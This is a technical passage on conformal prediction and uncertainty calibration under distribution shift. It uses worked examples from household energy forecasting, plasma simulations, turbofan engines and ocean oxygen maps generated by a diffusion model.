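Labels from the new conditions can restore coverage after any kind of shift, because the household can run ordinary split conformal prediction on the new days alone. The guarantee requires only that the labelled days and the later ones be exchangeable. Some methods try to work without these labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) calibrates a classifier on the labels it predicts for the new data, which improved coverage but produced larger prediction sets. Labels are unavoidable when nothing restricts how the data may change, and *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a lower bound on how many a classifier needs.

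Vakhshouri tested how many simulations of the new plasma shapes are enough. The first two result columns average over random draws of the labelled cases. The last column, calculated from conformal prediction theory, gives the coverage that one draw in 20 should fall below.

| Labelled cases | Mean coverage (nominal 90%) | Interval half-width | Coverage in the worst 5% of draws, theory |
|---|---|---|---|
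| 10 | 91.5% | 0.055 | below 74% |
| 30 | 90.3% | 0.026 | below 80% |
| 100 | 90.4% | 0.024 | below 85% |

With ten cases, the half-width is the largest of the ten errors, so the intervals are very wide on average. Thirty cases roughly halve the width, and 100 reduce it only a little more. Mean coverage is close to nominal in every row, but a user has only one draw, and its coverage can be lower. With 30 cases, Vakhshouri measured coverage of 82% or less in the worst 5% of draws. The corresponding figure for three other networks was 79% to 81%, which agrees with the theory.

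Even without a shift, about half of all large calibration sets give coverage below the nominal level (Pournaderi, 2026, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*). Users who need more certainty can aim for a higher nominal level, and Pournaderi calculates how much to raise it so that nearly all calibration sets, including weighted ones, give sufficient coverage.

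The labelled cases also have to be a random sample of the new conditions. Vakhshouri used the ensemble to choose which plasmas to simulate, but used those simulations only to retrain the members and set the interval width from 30 others chosen at random. Repeated measurements of one object don't count as separate cases either. In Lawal and colleagues' work on turbofan engines, constant-width intervals had 96% coverage on new engines when calibrated on engines absent from training, but 90% when calibrated on other measurements of the training engines.

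A new scalar fitted on these labels restores average coverage but, like any scalar calibration, leaves the ranking unchanged. When Vakhshouri refits the constant interval width, the ensemble's spread doesn't change, so it ranks the new shapes exactly as well as before.

The household can use its new labels for more than rescaling its intervals. From 30 days of data after it buys the car, it would see that nearly all its predictions are about 10 kWh too low. Adding 10 kWh to each prediction would work much better than widening every interval to include the error. Fitting a separate scaling factor for each group of days could change the ranking, but each group needs at least nine labels at the 90% level, so 30 labels allow at most three groups.

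Retraining the members on the new labels could also change the ranking, but in the plasma study it mainly improved accuracy. The average error on new shapes fell from 0.0138 with only the 30 calibration cases to 0.0122 when the members had trained on all 6,999 available simulations. Vakhshouri needed 107 simulations to get half of that improvement when choosing them by the ensemble's spread, and 119 when choosing them at random. That is 10% fewer, and Vakhshouri's criterion for success was 30% fewer.

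A few labels aren't enough to judge reliably whether the ranking is good. If uncertainty and error are unrelated, Spearman's correlation between them over $n$ cases has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.19 for 30 cases and 0.10 for 100. A measured correlation of 0.3 on 30 new days could easily be due to chance.

### Learning from earlier shifts

If no labels from the new conditions exist yet, recalibration can use errors from similar earlier shifts. For example, the molecular study calibrated on molecules with new scaffolds, which restored nominal coverage on other new scaffolds.

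*Multi-model ocean oxygen fields predicted by conditional diffusion models* (Vogt and Zanna, 2026) applies the idea to climate models, which are physical simulations of the Earth. Many of these calculate ocean temperature and salinity but not oxygen. Vogt and Zanna trained a *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate oxygen maps from the temperature and salinity maps. Its uncertainty at each location is the standard deviation across 50 samples from one network, so this isn't a deep ensemble. The shift occurs when the network is applied to a climate model that wasn't used in training.

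They measured the effect of this shift by leaving out each of 14 climate models in turn, training on the others and predicting the missing one. At each location, the correction factor is

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\text{average squared error over climate models}}{\text{average variance of the samples}}}.$$

They then smoothed the squared factors across neighbouring locations. To test the correction fairly, they computed each climate model's factors only from the errors on the other 13.

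The median factor was about 12, so the uncorrected spread was far too small. The correction raised coverage of the 96% intervals from 21% to 87%. It also lowered the CRPS for 11 of the 14 climate models, with a median reduction of 18%.

After the correction, the ratio of spread to error averaged 1.0, but for single climate models it ranged from 0.2 to 2.7. The correction factor varies by location, so it can change which parts of the ocean look most uncertain. But at any one location, every climate model gets the same factor, so the correction can't change which climate models' predictions look least reliable there. Vogt and Zanna warn against reading the corrected spread as an uncertainty for a single climate model.

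Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that this approach could provide a guarantee if the groups are themselves random draws from a larger population. The number of groups then limits the nominal level, however many measurements each contains. The rule that requires nine calibration days for a 90% interval would require at least 24 climate models for a finite 96% interval. The new group must also come from the same population as the earlier ones. Errors from ten past cold spells could help the household set its intervals for the next cold spell, but not for the month when it buys an electric car.
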